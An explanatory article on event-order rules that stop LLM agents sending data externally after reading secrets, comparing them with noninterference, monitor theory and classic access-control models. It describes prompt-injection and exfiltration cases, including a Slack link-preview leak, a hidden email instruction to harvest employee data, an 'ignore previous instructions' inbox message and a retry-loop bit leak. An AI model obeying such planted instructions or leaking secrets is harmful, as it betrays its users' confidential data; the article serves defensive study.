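# Event-Order Rules and Information Flow in the Tool Calls of Language-Model Agents

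## Agents, tool traces and the rule "no external send after reading secrets"

An event-order rule is a safety rule that allows or forbids an AI agent's action based only on which kinds of events came before it. A typical example forbids an agent to send anything to an outsider once it has read something secret. Such a rule is easy to enforce because the enforcing program needs only a running list of what the agent has done, and several designs for securing agents have adopted some version of it since 2024. The rule is meant to control information flow, which is whether what an outsider sees depends on data that the outsider should not learn. The order of events often matches the flow of information, but when it doesn't, the rule can stop a harmless email or let a real leak through.

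### How an agent works

The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent built on a large language model as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools. A tool is an operation that the model can request, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Models access many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server offers tools for language models to call, each with a name and a description of its inputs.

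A language model requests tool calls, and the application around it carries them out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process for developers who build on its Claude models. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. When the model needs a tool, it replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then either calls another tool or gives its final answer.

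This loop makes it possible to enforce a safety rule, because there is always a program between the model's request and the actual operation that can refuse the request. That program has to run where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of such a call only after it has finished, which is too late for a check inside the application to block it.

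The loop also keeps old material available to the model. Willison points out that the earlier steps of the conversation serve as the agent's short-term memory. Unless the application has trimmed the conversation, a salary figure read from a file at step two is still in the model's context at step forty and can end up in an email the model writes then. A session is one such conversation, from its empty start to its end. Willison says long-term memory is best built from extra tools, which let the agent save a note in one session and load it in another.

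A trace is the record of an agent's run. Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, define it as a sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₙ in which each item is a user message, an agent message, a tool call or a tool's output. Their analyser reads the trace just before a tool call runs and raises an error if the call would break a rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, also include retrieved documents and the agent's memory operations, among other things. They distinguish what happened, which is all a bare trace can establish, from what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it.

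When several agents work at once, there may be no single order of events. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore place one event before another only if the same participant produced both in that order, if a message or tool result connects them, or if a chain of such links does. For one assistant that does one thing at a time, a plain list of events is enough.

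### Sources, sinks and two ways to leak

Security engineers describe a leak as a path from a source to a sink, terms that come from the analysis of ordinary programs. Balunović and colleagues call a tool a source if its output contains private data, and a sink if it may send data to untrusted outsiders. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the same two terms, but by "source" it means an attacker's way of influencing the agent, such as a web page the agent will read. Both kinds of source matter for leaks, so here a source is any event that brings secret or untrusted data to the agent, and a sink is any event that can carry data to someone not entitled to it.

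Sinks are hard to list. Balunović and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer feedback in a spreadsheet and sends a summary to its own user on Slack, a workplace chat service. This can leak data outside the company because Slack by default fetches a preview of every link in a message. A customer can write an instruction into the feedback form telling the agent to include a link whose address contains an encoded copy of the document. Slack then requests that address, and the document ends up in the log of the customer's web server. The attack worked on two widely used agent systems, whose providers fixed it after the disclosure. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that loading an image or showing the user a link to click can also leak data. Fetching a web page is both a source and a sink, because the page that comes back is untrusted and the address that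 goes out can carry data.

*The lethal trifecta* is Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Such an agent is at risk because the model receives the user's request, web pages and incoming emails as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading. An attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, hiding instructions in data the agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. OpenAI published an example that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, but partway down it tells any assistant working on the mailbox to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT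 to research the day's emails about a new-employee process. OpenAI adds that the model refuses such attacks in most of the cases it knows of. Filters that look for the hidden instructions are an uncertain remedy. When Balunović and colleagues ran an existing detector on five customer comments, it flagged a harmless one and missed the one that contained the attack, though five comments are too few to show how often detectors fail.

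An agent can leak private data without an attacker by picking the wrong recipient, attaching the wrong file or putting more into a message than its user wanted. It needs only access to the data and a way to send it. NIST lists the behaviour of uncompromised models as a separate threat to confidentiality, alongside attacks and planted backdoors. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also discusses accidental harm to users alongside malicious attacks. It is less clear how often agents leak by accident; NIST gave no figure and was still asking the public for evidence in early 2026. Some defences cover only attacks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline that starts from Willison's trifecta, lets an unsupervised agent combine at most two of three risky properties in a session, and Meta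 warns that following it does not protect against the agent's own mistakes. A rule about the order of events applies in the same way whether a hidden instruction or the agent's own mistake led to the send.

### An office assistant and four runs

Suppose an office assistant can read and write files, save memories, fetch web pages and send email. It has access to two files. The secret file, `salaries.xlsx`, lists everyone's pay and the size of this year's bonus pool. The public file, `agenda.txt`, gives the programme for a staff day, including lunch for twelve on Thursday. The only outside recipient is a caterer, who should learn about the lunch but not the pay.

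In run A, the user first asks for the total wage bill, and the assistant reads `salaries.xlsx` to answer. The user then asks the assistant to order lunch. The assistant reads `agenda.txt` and emails the caterer a booking for twelve on Thursday, using only details from the agenda.

In run B the assistant reads `salaries.xlsx` and emails the caterer a summary of it. The caterer's menu page may have contained a hidden instruction, or the assistant may have confused two recipients. Palumbo and colleagues leave the reason out of their model of an agent, which requires only that the attempted email appear in the record after the events the agent had observed.

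Run C spans two sessions. In the first, the assistant reads `salaries.xlsx` and writes the same summary to a new file, `notes.txt`. In the second, which starts with an empty conversation, it reads `notes.txt` and emails the contents to the caterer.

In run D, the user wants a larger party if there is money for it. The assistant reads `salaries.xlsx` and books the large room with the caterer only if the bonus pool exceeds 200,000 euros. The booking email names a room and a date but contains no word or number from the spreadsheet.

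### The rule and its verdicts

Under the rule, once the assistant has read a secret file, it may not send anything to an outsider for the rest of the session. The rule also has a short form in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order. Each session starts with an empty record.

A check that looked at one call at a time could not replace this rule, because reading the salary file and writing to the caterer are each legitimate for this assistant. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes four classes of requirement, including that a refund may follow only after a policy check and that a send after untrusted reading needs fresh confirmation. For each class, there is a trace that breaks the requirement even though every call in it also occurs in some permitted trace, so a guard without memory misses all four violations. Ravindran and Deochake (2026)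 give a simpler example in *ToolGuardian*, where network access is fine for a weather query but may be unsafe after the agent has read sensitive local data. They tested their system on 20 scenarios, covering both single calls and combinations. With all its rules in place, it judged every scenario correctly. Performance dropped substantially when they removed the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's effects match what it declares. The test is small and they wrote the scenarios themselves, but it does show how much the system relies on the record of earlier calls.

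The office assistant's rule is a simple version of a widely circulated one. A post on the MCP project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example policy that "open-world tools are blocked in sessions that have accessed private data", where open-world tools are those that interact with outside parties. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), the whole session carries a classification that rises with what the agent reads. In one example, an agent's first call opens a restricted legal memo, and the system blocks its next outbound call. Meta describes a one-way switch that lets an agent browse the internet and then move on to internal systems, provided that its communication is turned off when it does.

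Balunović and colleagues wrote an early version of this rule, titled "No emails after reading PII" (personally identifying information), with an exception for emails to the document's owner. Their policy language has an arrow for such rules, which they introduce as a condition on information flow. By its definition, however, a → b holds whenever a comes before b in the trace, even if nothing from a reached b.

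The reason for the reset between sessions is that Meta equates a new session with a fresh context window, the text the model has in front of it. A model that starts with an empty window cannot repeat a salary it read the day before, unless something carries the salary over from the earlier session.

Applied to the four runs, the rule gives these results:

| Run | Events that count, in order | Would the email tell the caterer anything about pay? | Rule |
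|---|---|---|---|
| A | read `salaries.xlsx`, read `agenda.txt`, email the booking | No | Blocks the email |
| B | read `salaries.xlsx`, email a summary of it | Yes, openly | Blocks the email |
| C | read `salaries.xlsx`, write `notes.txt`; new session; read `notes.txt`, email it | Yes, openly | Allows everything |
| D | read `salaries.xlsx`, book the large room if the pool exceeds 200,000 euros | Yes, one fact | Blocks the email |

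The rule is meant to stop runs like Run B, and it does. Run D is less obvious. The email's text contains nothing confidential, but a caterer who knows the condition can infer from the booking that the bonus pool is above 200,000 euros. This is a leak by the strict standard of noninterference, which requires that changing the secret change nothing an outsider sees. The rule blocks the email without inspecting its text.

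In run A the caterer would have learned from the blocked email that twelve people want lunch on Thursday. The rule would have allowed the same email if the user had asked for lunch before the wage bill. In run C the caterer receives the summary that the rule blocked in run B. Neither session breaks the rule, because the first contains no external send and the second contains no read of a file marked as secret.

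Palumbo and colleagues observe that an email may be safe when its body depends only on a public document and unsafe when it also depends on a sensitive file, and that one cannot always tell which is the case from the call alone. The list of earlier events is not enough to tell either. The text below explains why a rule that stops B and D goes wrong on A and C, and what one would have to know about a run, beyond the order of its events, to get all four right.

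## What it means for a secret to flow, and why watching one run cannot decide it

Whether an email reveals anything about pay to the caterer depends on what the assistant would have sent if the pay had been different. In run A, it would have sent the same booking for twelve. In run D, a smaller bonus pool would have meant no large room. Security researchers have had an exact form of this test since 1982, and have argued since 2000 that no program watching a single run can apply it correctly in every case.

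### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, stated the condition for a computer that several users share. A group G does not interfere with a group H if nothing that members of G do has any effect on what members of H see. To make this exact, they model the computer as a machine whose users issue commands. Take any sequence w of commands, and write view(w, u) for what user u sees after it. Now strike out every command that came from G and call the shorter sequence w − G. Then G does not interfere with H exactly when

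view(w, u) = view(w − G, u), for every sequence w and every user u in H.

The definition compares a history with an alternative history in which G did nothing. Suppose, for example, that the commands for creating, writing and deleting a file F do not interfere with u, and that F did not exist at the start. Then u will always get the answer that F does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it since. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits the idea with providing a formal basis for military secrecy policies and their verification.

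The version in common use today changes the secret instead of deleting commands. *Noninterference*, as *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) puts it, requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. For the office assistant, let p stand for everything that is not secret (the user's requests, the agenda, the caterer's web pages), let s stand for the contents of `salaries.xlsx`, and let Out(p, s) be everything the caterer receives. The assistant keeps the salaries from the caterer if

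Out(p, s₀) = Out(p, s₁), for every p and every pair of spreadsheets s₀ and s₁.

The condition has to hold for every pair because a single pair can miss a leak. The assistant in run D books the large room whether the pool is 210,000 or 260,000 euros, so a tester who tried only those two spreadsheets would find nothing wrong. Comparing 190,000 with 210,000 would reveal the leak.

The definition does not depend on how the secret travels. If changing the spreadsheet changes anything the caterer receives, the condition fails, whether the change is a copied figure, a summary or the choice of a room. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, a paper on checking agents' tool calls just before they run, point out that encoded, hashed, paraphrased and fragmented copies therefore need no separate tests. The amount revealed doesn't matter either, so an assistant that reveals one fact about the bonus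 pool fails just as one that forwards the whole spreadsheet does. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude the case where somebody infers a secret from pieces of information they were entitled to have.

### When the model samples its output

The equation above suits a machine that always does the same thing with the same inputs. A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request and the same spreadsheet can produce two different emails. The two-run definition counts this as a violation. *Model checking of hyperproperties* gives an example in which an editor holds two recommendations on an article, "accept" and "major revision", and follows a different one in each of two runs. An observer who already knew both recommendations learns no secret, but the condition fails because the outputs differ.

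One repair, which researchers call generalised noninterference, is to consider only which outputs are possible. The editor's free choice is then allowed as long as either outcome could have occurred whatever the secret was. This is too weak for an agent, as an example from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows. A system outputs 0, 1, or a secret bit h, and nothing specifies how it chooses among the three. It passes because both outputs are possible for either value of h. But if the three choices are equally likely, the output is 0 with probability 2/3 when h is 0 and 1/3 when h is 1. An outsider who guesses that h equals the output will be right two times out of three.

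So the thing to compare is the whole distribution. *Probabilistic noninterference* requires that each thing the outsider might see have the same probability whatever the secret is. Li and colleagues write a version for tool-using agents that allows a small tolerance δ:

d(Out(p, s₀), Out(p, s₁)) ≤ δ, for every p, s₀ and s₁,

where Out is now a probability distribution and d measures how far apart two distributions are. One such measure is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. With that measure, δ has a plain meaning. If an outsider thinks two spreadsheets equally likely, then seeing the output once lets them guess the right one with probability at most (1 + δ)/2, which is 51% for a δ of 0.02. A tolerance that hardly matters for one email may matter for an assistant that sends thousands of them about the same spreadsheet,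 because the outsider can pool what they have seen. Li and colleagues use the condition as a yardstick and do not claim that their own system meets it.

If two runs differ only in the secret and produce different emails, they prove a leak in a deterministic program but not in a sampled model, whose emails might have differed anyway. As Li and colleagues note, the condition compares distributions, so no finite sample of runs can prove that an agent violates it. A tester can still collect statistical evidence, but detecting a small leak takes a great many runs. Suppose an assistant books the large room in 51% of runs when the pool is high and in 50% when it is low. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a tester would need about 39,000 runs with each spreadsheet.

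Benchmarks therefore tend to measure something simpler. *AgentSecBench* (2026) starts from noninterference and treats an agent as a randomised map from trusted instructions and untrusted data to an output. Its evaluator checks whether the output breaks a stated condition, allowing for permitted leakage. This can count the leaks described in advance, but an output can depend on a secret without breaking any stated condition.

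In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove probabilistic noninterference for agents written in a small language designed for the purpose, whose programs can hold conversations with a model and run code the model has written. Their theorem covers every program in the language, and they checked the proof by computer. Like nearly all such guarantees, theirs is *termination-insensitive*, meaning it disregards what an outsider learns from whether a program finishes. This usually leaks about one bit per run, but it leaks much more if something outside the protected part keeps restarting the program. Garby and colleagues describe such a gap in CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, which runs its policy check inside an ordinary retry loop. An attacker's code can learn from each attempt whether the check blocked it, and so extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

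### Schneider's argument about monitors

An *execution monitor* follows the steps of one run and stops the run when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls work this way, and so does the program that checks an agent's tool calls against a list of earlier events. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies execution monitors can enforce.

Schneider represents a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a system as the set of all the runs it could produce. A security policy is any yes-or-no test on such sets, a deliberately broad definition that includes noninterference. A monitor has access only to the steps taken so far in the current run, not to future steps or to other runs the system could have produced. Compilers and theorem-provers don't count as monitors, because they analyse a program's text to reason about all of its runs. Schneider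 uses this restriction on monitors to derive three requirements that a policy must meet for a monitor to enforce it.

The policy has to judge each run separately. In symbols, there must be a test T on single runs such that a system Π satisfies the policy exactly when

T(σ) holds for every run σ in Π.

Schneider calls a policy of this form a *property*. "Only Alice can read file F" is one, because a run in which Bob reads the file violates it regardless of the system's other runs. A limit on the average response time over all runs is not a property, since a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

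For a monitor to enforce a policy, a run that violates the policy must remain in violation however it continues. Suppose a run breaks the policy at step five but would satisfy it again at step seven. The monitor cannot let it continue, because the run might end at step six. *Execution Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, includes a policy that fails this condition. The policy requires everything a program writes to a public channel to be written to a secret channel too. A run violates it after the public write, then satisfies it again once the copy is made.

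Finally, a monitor must be able to identify a bad run after a finite number of steps. The rule "every request is eventually served" fails this condition because a monitor can never be sure that a waiting request will wait forever.

A policy that meets all three requirements is a *safety property*, a term from Leslie Lamport. Informally, it forbids some bad thing that would occur at a definite step and that nothing later could undo. A monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties.

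You cannot decide whether information flows by judging each run separately. Schneider credits the proof to John McLean and argues as follows. In the set of all conceivable runs, each value of a variable x appears with each value of a variable y, so you learn nothing about x from seeing y. In the subset of runs where y equals x, you learn x exactly from seeing y. If the policy were a test on single runs, this subset would have to pass because the full set does. It fails, so no monitor enforces exactly the policy that y must reveal nothing about x.

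By the same argument, installing a monitor can cause a leak. A monitor of this kind can only rule out runs. Ruling out runs never breaks a safety property, so operators can safely combine several monitors, but it can break noninterference. Suppose an assistant chooses between the large and the small room by tossing a coin, so its bookings reveal nothing about the bonus pool. If an operator adds a monitor that blocks small-room bookings whenever the pool exceeds 200,000 euros, a caterer who knows about the monitor can conclude from a small-room booking that the pool is not above 200,000 euros.

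### One secret bit

The problem is easiest to see with the smallest possible secret. Suppose a program reads a secret bit and writes one public bit. Only four deterministic programs can do this:

| Program | Output when the secret is 0 | Output when the secret is 1 | Does the output reveal the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Flip | 1 | 0 | Yes |

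*Always 0* and *Copy* both produce the run "secret 0, output 0". The two recordings are identical, so a monitor has to give them the same verdict. Allowing the run lets a leaking program through, and stopping it interferes with a harmless one. The same is true of the other three possible runs, because each also occurs in one harmless program and one leaking one. A monitor that never disturbs a harmless program must therefore allow all four runs, so it never stops *Copy* or *Flip*.

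Stopping only one of *Copy*'s runs does not prevent the leak. Suppose the monitor allows "secret 0, output 0" but stops "secret 1, output 1". *Copy* then writes 0 when the secret is 0 and nothing when the secret is 1, so an outsider who knows about the monitor can infer from the missing output that the secret is 1.

Run A has the same problem on a larger scale. The record shows that the assistant read the salaries, read the agenda and booked lunch for twelve. An assistant that takes the number of guests from the agenda would produce this record, but so would one that books for twelve when the bonus pool is healthy and for eight when it is not. We know the booking is harmless only because we stipulated in the example where the number came from.

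Li and colleagues show why inspecting an agent's software before it runs often fails to reveal leaks, even though a program's text, unlike a single run, contains information about all its runs. They describe an email skill (a reusable package of instructions and code for an agent) whose code only calls a send function with some text. The instructions for composing the text are in ordinary English. A benign version tells the model to fill in a fixed template, and a malicious version with identical code tells it to copy a password out of its context. Li and colleagues prove that if the evidence available before the run leads to the same judgment on a safe version and a leaking one, a reviewer who must never approve a leak has to keep the runtime check in place for both. The theorem does not rule out evidence that distinguishes the versions, and a reviewer who reads the English may well find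 it, but an attacker can write English whose effect on the model the reviewer fails to foresee.

### From properties to hyperproperties

"Do not send after reading" meets all of Schneider's requirements. In fact he uses it as his first example of an enforceable policy. His monitor for it is a machine with two states, one for "no file read yet" and one for "file read". A read moves the machine from the first state to the other, and in the "file read" state it has no move available for a send, so it stops the program there. Clarkson and Schneider write the same rule as a set of runs:

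The set { t : there are no i < j such that step i of t is a file read and step j is a network write } contains the traces in which no network write comes after a file read.

Whether a run belongs to this set does not depend on any other run. A run falls outside the set at the first write after a read, and no later step can undo that.

Schneider's *Science of Security*, a set of slides on the history of the field, lists "Don't send msg after reading file F" among the enforceable policies and "Value of x is not correlated with value of y" among the unenforceable ones. Although the two can sound alike when applied to an agent, only the first can be checked on a single run, by looking for a send after a read of F. A single run has only one value of x and one value of y, and a correlation can't be computed from one pair of values.

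Clarkson and Schneider call this wider class of policies *hyperproperties*. A property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the system's whole set of runs is one of those sets. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is a bound on the average response time across runs. All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined were hyperproperties that are not properties. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive because no definition of an information-flow policy is universally accepted.

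The bad thing that violates a safety property is a finite piece of one run, while for some forms of noninterference it is a pair of runs that look alike to the outsider at the start and later look different. To check for such a pair, one can run two copies of a deterministic program side by side with different secrets and treat them as a single system. "The outputs never differ" is then an ordinary safety property of that system. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this method works for every hyperproperty whose bad thing involves a fixed maximum number of runs. An operator could apply it to an agent by giving a second copy a dummy spreadsheet and comparing the emails, but with a sampled model the comparison runs into the statistical problem described above.

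Standard temporal logic can express the rule about sending in a short formula, but it can refer to only one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduces extensions that quantify over several runs at once, so that one can write "for any two runs with the same public inputs, the public outputs agree". These formulas are useful for checking a model of a system in advance, but they do not help a monitor that has access to only the current run.

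### Monitors that can do more, and events they cannot stop

Schneider's monitors can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study *edit automata*, monitors that can also suppress actions or insert their own. They require that a monitor's output always satisfy the policy, and that a run that already satisfied the policy keep its meaning.

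Edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as the rule about copying public output to a secret channel. The monitor can hold the public message back, write the copy itself and then release the message, so an outside observer never sees a run that breaks the rule. Ligatti and colleagues show that, with minor exceptions, such monitors can enforce every policy under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. These policies include all safety properties and some that require something to happen eventually.

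Even with this extra power, an edit automaton cannot enforce noninterference, because it still receives one run at a time. As Ligatti and colleagues say, it can therefore enforce only properties. Their example of a policy it cannot enforce is a requirement that the cryptographic keys a program generates be uniformly distributed over all its runs. A monitor cannot determine from one key whether the distribution is uniform, just as it cannot determine from one booking whether the booking's probability depends on the bonus pool.

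Monitors can enforce less than Schneider's requirements alone suggest. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Suppose a rule says that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until enough time has passed. A rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units is also a safety property, since a missed deadline is definite and irreversible, but the monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider had noticed such cases, and Basin and colleagues gave a necessary and sufficient condition for enforceability. Roughly, each violation must come about through an action that the monitor could have prevented. For any rule that a finite-state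 machine can express, such as the two-state rule about sending, a procedure can decide whether the rule is enforceable and, if so, construct the monitor.

Agents have events of this sort, such as the web searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers, where the application cannot block them. A rule inside the application that forbids searching after the agent has read the salaries is therefore a safety property, but the application can only record a breach, not prevent it. To be sure of preventing a breach, the application would have to act earlier, for instance by withdrawing the search tool before it lets the agent open the salary file.

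### Enforcing something stricter

Schneider's result concerns enforcing noninterference exactly, so a monitor could still enforce something stricter. He observes in a footnote that monitors which claim to prevent information flow do this. The approach is to find a safety property such that any system whose runs all satisfy it has no leak. A monitor can enforce that property and so prevent leaks.

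In the one-bit example, a monitor could forbid any output once the program has read the secret. None of the four programs would then produce output, whatever the secret is, so an observer would learn nothing about it. But the monitor would block the two harmless programs as well as *Copy* and *Flip*. Schneider warns about this overrestriction and points to the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs at all.

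Some stricter policies disrupt less harmless behaviour than others, but there need not be a best one. A monitor that can rewrite outputs might replace every output with 0. This makes *Copy* and *Flip* safe and leaves *Always 0* unchanged, but it alters *Always 1*. Replacing every output with 1 would instead preserve *Always 1* and alter *Always 0*. No monitor can leave both harmless programs unchanged and still stop the leaking ones, so the designer has to decide which harmless behaviour to give up. Garby and colleagues' language makes a similar choice. It attaches a label to every value and lets programs refuse a tool call based on those labels. One run is enough to read the labels, but not to determine whether a value actually depends on a secret.

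The rule against sending after reading a secret file corresponds to the monitor that imposes silence. It lets the assistant send the caterer any email before opening `salaries.xlsx`, on the reasoning that an email cannot depend on a file the assistant has not read. That reasoning holds only if the record captures every way the secret can reach the assistant and every way it can leave. In run C, the salaries reached the assistant through `notes.txt`, which the record did not count as secret.

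## What an event-order rule guarantees, and on which assumptions

The rule against sending after a secret read is stricter than noninterference, so in principle it can prevent leaks completely. Whether it does so in practice depends on which events the operator counts as reads and sends, when the check runs, and what the agent holds at the start.

### The formula and its one-bit monitor

In temporal logic, the rule is

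□(external send → ¬◆ secret read)

"External send" and "secret read" are statements that are true or false of each step in a trace. The sign → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", □ means "at every step", and ◆ means "at this step or an earlier one". The formula requires that whenever a step is an external send, neither that step nor any earlier one is a secret read.

One can also write the rule in future-time form, as □(secret read → □¬ external send), which forbids every external send once a secret has been read. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* includes a similar rule that forbids changes to a file after the anti-money-laundering check. Both forms forbid the same traces, but the past-time form suits a monitor better because it refers only to steps the monitor has already reached.

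The monitor does not have to reread the trace at each step. "◆ secret read" is true at step i exactly when step i is a secret read or "◆ secret read" was already true at step i − 1. One bit, b, can therefore carry the answer forward:

- When the session starts, b is 0.
- Before each call, the monitor sets b to 1 if the call is a secret read, and otherwise leaves b alone.
- If the call is an external send and b is now 1, the monitor refuses it. A refused call never runs, so b returns to its previous value.

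The monitor needs this bit because it must treat the same email differently depending on whether a secret read came before it. It needs no more memory, because two histories that leave b at the same value lead to the same verdicts on everything that follows. Other safety properties can need far more memory. Schneider's example is a requirement that a variable always equal the sum of its previous values, for which the monitor must store a total that can grow without limit.

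ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks a whole library of temporal rules. For each rule, it stores only the conditions that the rest of the run must still satisfy. Because this memory is so small, the check takes the same amount of computation at step four hundred as at step four.

### The same bit as a label

Another way to protect secrets is context-level tracking, in which the monitor keeps one label for everything the model has read so far. With two labels, public and secret, the context starts as public, and after each read it takes the stricter of its own label and the label of the new material. Before a send, the monitor checks that the recipient may see material with the context's label. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), a tutorial on such schemes, bases them on axioms by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning,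 which require a set of labels, a relation that fixes which labels' data may flow to which others, and an operation that gives the label of combined data.

If 0 stands for public and 1 for secret, the stricter of two labels is 1 whenever either of them is 1. The context's label therefore becomes 1 at the first secret read and stays 1, and an outsider may receive something only while it is 0. This label always equals the bit b, so the event-order rule and two-label context tracking allow and refuse the same calls on every trace.

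Adopting the rule therefore means adopting a very cautious theory of information flow, in which everything the model does after a read depends on everything it has read. Because the label can only become stricter, a long session tends to end with most of its useful actions blocked, a problem known as label creep.

The equivalence also holds for more than one kind of secret. Suppose the company's accountant may see pay but not medical notes, and its insurer may see medical notes but not pay. The monitor then needs one bit for pay and one for medical notes, and together they form the context's label. The same policy can be written as three event-order rules: the agent may not send anything to the accountant after reading medical notes, to the insurer after reading pay, or to the caterer after reading either.

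### "No write down" and the Chinese Wall

The idea dates from the 1970s, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, built a mathematical model of military secrecy. In their model, nobody may read above their clearance, and a program may write to a file only if the file is classified at least as high as everything the program takes as input. The second rule, usually called "no write down", protects against a program that copies secrets while a person with the right clearance is running it. An assistant that has read a malicious web page is much like such a program.

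Emailing the caterer amounts to writing to an unclassified file. The agent's input is everything in its context, including files it read long ago. So with two levels of classification, "no write down" forbids any email to the caterer after the agent has read `salaries.xlsx`.

Bell and LaPadula's rules compare labels, whereas a policy that came from finance depends explicitly on a person's history. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) models the code of practice for market analysts, who must not advise a company when they hold inside information about its competitor. The model groups the files about each company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open any dataset at first. After opening Oil Company A's, the analyst may still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had started with Oil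 Company B, the system would have blocked access to Oil Company A's files instead.

To enforce this, the system keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. Every cell starts as false and becomes true when that user opens that file. The agent monitor's bit b is a table of this kind with only one row, for the session, and one column, for all the secret files together.

Brewer and Nash argue that fixed labels cannot express the Chinese Wall policy. If an analyst falls ill, management may let a colleague take over a company's files only if the colleague has never opened a competitor's files, and the colleague's clearance does not record that. Their claim is contested, since a system can express the policy with labels if it treats a user and each program running for that user as separate subjects. The two-label version of the agent rule shows on a small scale how a label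 can record history, because the context's label changes as the agent reads.

An agent also loses permissions as it works, as Brewer and Nash's analysts do. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) point out that the Brewer–Nash model can revoke write access. An analyst who has opened only Oil Company A's files may write to them, but loses that permission after opening Bank A's, because the bank's information could then end up in the oil company's files. They also found that the original paper's definition of write access was incomplete and open to several interpretations. The office assistant starts with permission to email the caterer and loses it on opening `salaries.xlsx`. Unlike the Chinese Wall, which works in both directions, the agent rule works in only one, so an assistant that has already emailed the caterer may still open the salary file.

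### How agent tools express the rule

Some current tools let a developer write the rule in a line or two. The arrow in Balunović and colleagues' policy language also appears in the documentation of Guardrails, Invariant Labs' software for checking agents' traces. In *Dataflow Rules*, Invariant Labs presents the arrow as the centre of its "data flow checking" and says that the arrow detects flows precisely. On the same page, it describes `->` as matching one event followed by another, with any number of steps in between.

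In one of its examples, a user pastes a GitHub access token, which works like a password, into the conversation. The rule raises an error if the agent later opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) or adds a comment. The rule does not inspect the pull request, so it would raise the same error for a spelling correction as for a pull request that contains the token.

Another rule, in Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails*, gives the error "Attempted to send PII in an email" when an earlier tool result contained personal information and the email's recipient is outside the company. An assistant that reads a staff list and then emails a lunch order to a restaurant triggers this error, even if the order names nobody.

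Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules* applies the arrow to prompt injection. A user asks an agent to check the inbox and send a report to a manager. The inbox contains a colleague's meeting schedule and an attacker's email telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. The rule stops the agent from sending the report because a detector has flagged the inbox, whether or not the attacker's email influenced the report.

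Calling the arrow a flow operator is partly defensible, because data cannot flow from an event to an earlier one. A rule that covers every source and sink, and blocks every sink call that comes after a source call, will therefore block every flow from a source to a sink. An alarm from such a rule means that a leak was possible at that point. Invariant Labs also offers a second arrow, `~>`, which matches only events that directly follow each other. It is useful for pairing a call with its result, but a rule against leaks that used it would miss any leak in which the agent did something harmless between the read and the send.

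Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give their rule language an exact meaning. Their system, Agent-C, has a predicate Seq that is true if the trace contains one specified call and, later, another. The office assistant's rule is the negation of such a statement:

¬Seq(read_file(path = p), p == "salaries.xlsx", send_email(to = r), r == "caterer")

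When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it provisionally to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. A solver then checks whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. It can resume an open-weight model from an earlier point in the generated text, but it has to resubmit the whole prompt to a commercial model. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that reports the error to the model.

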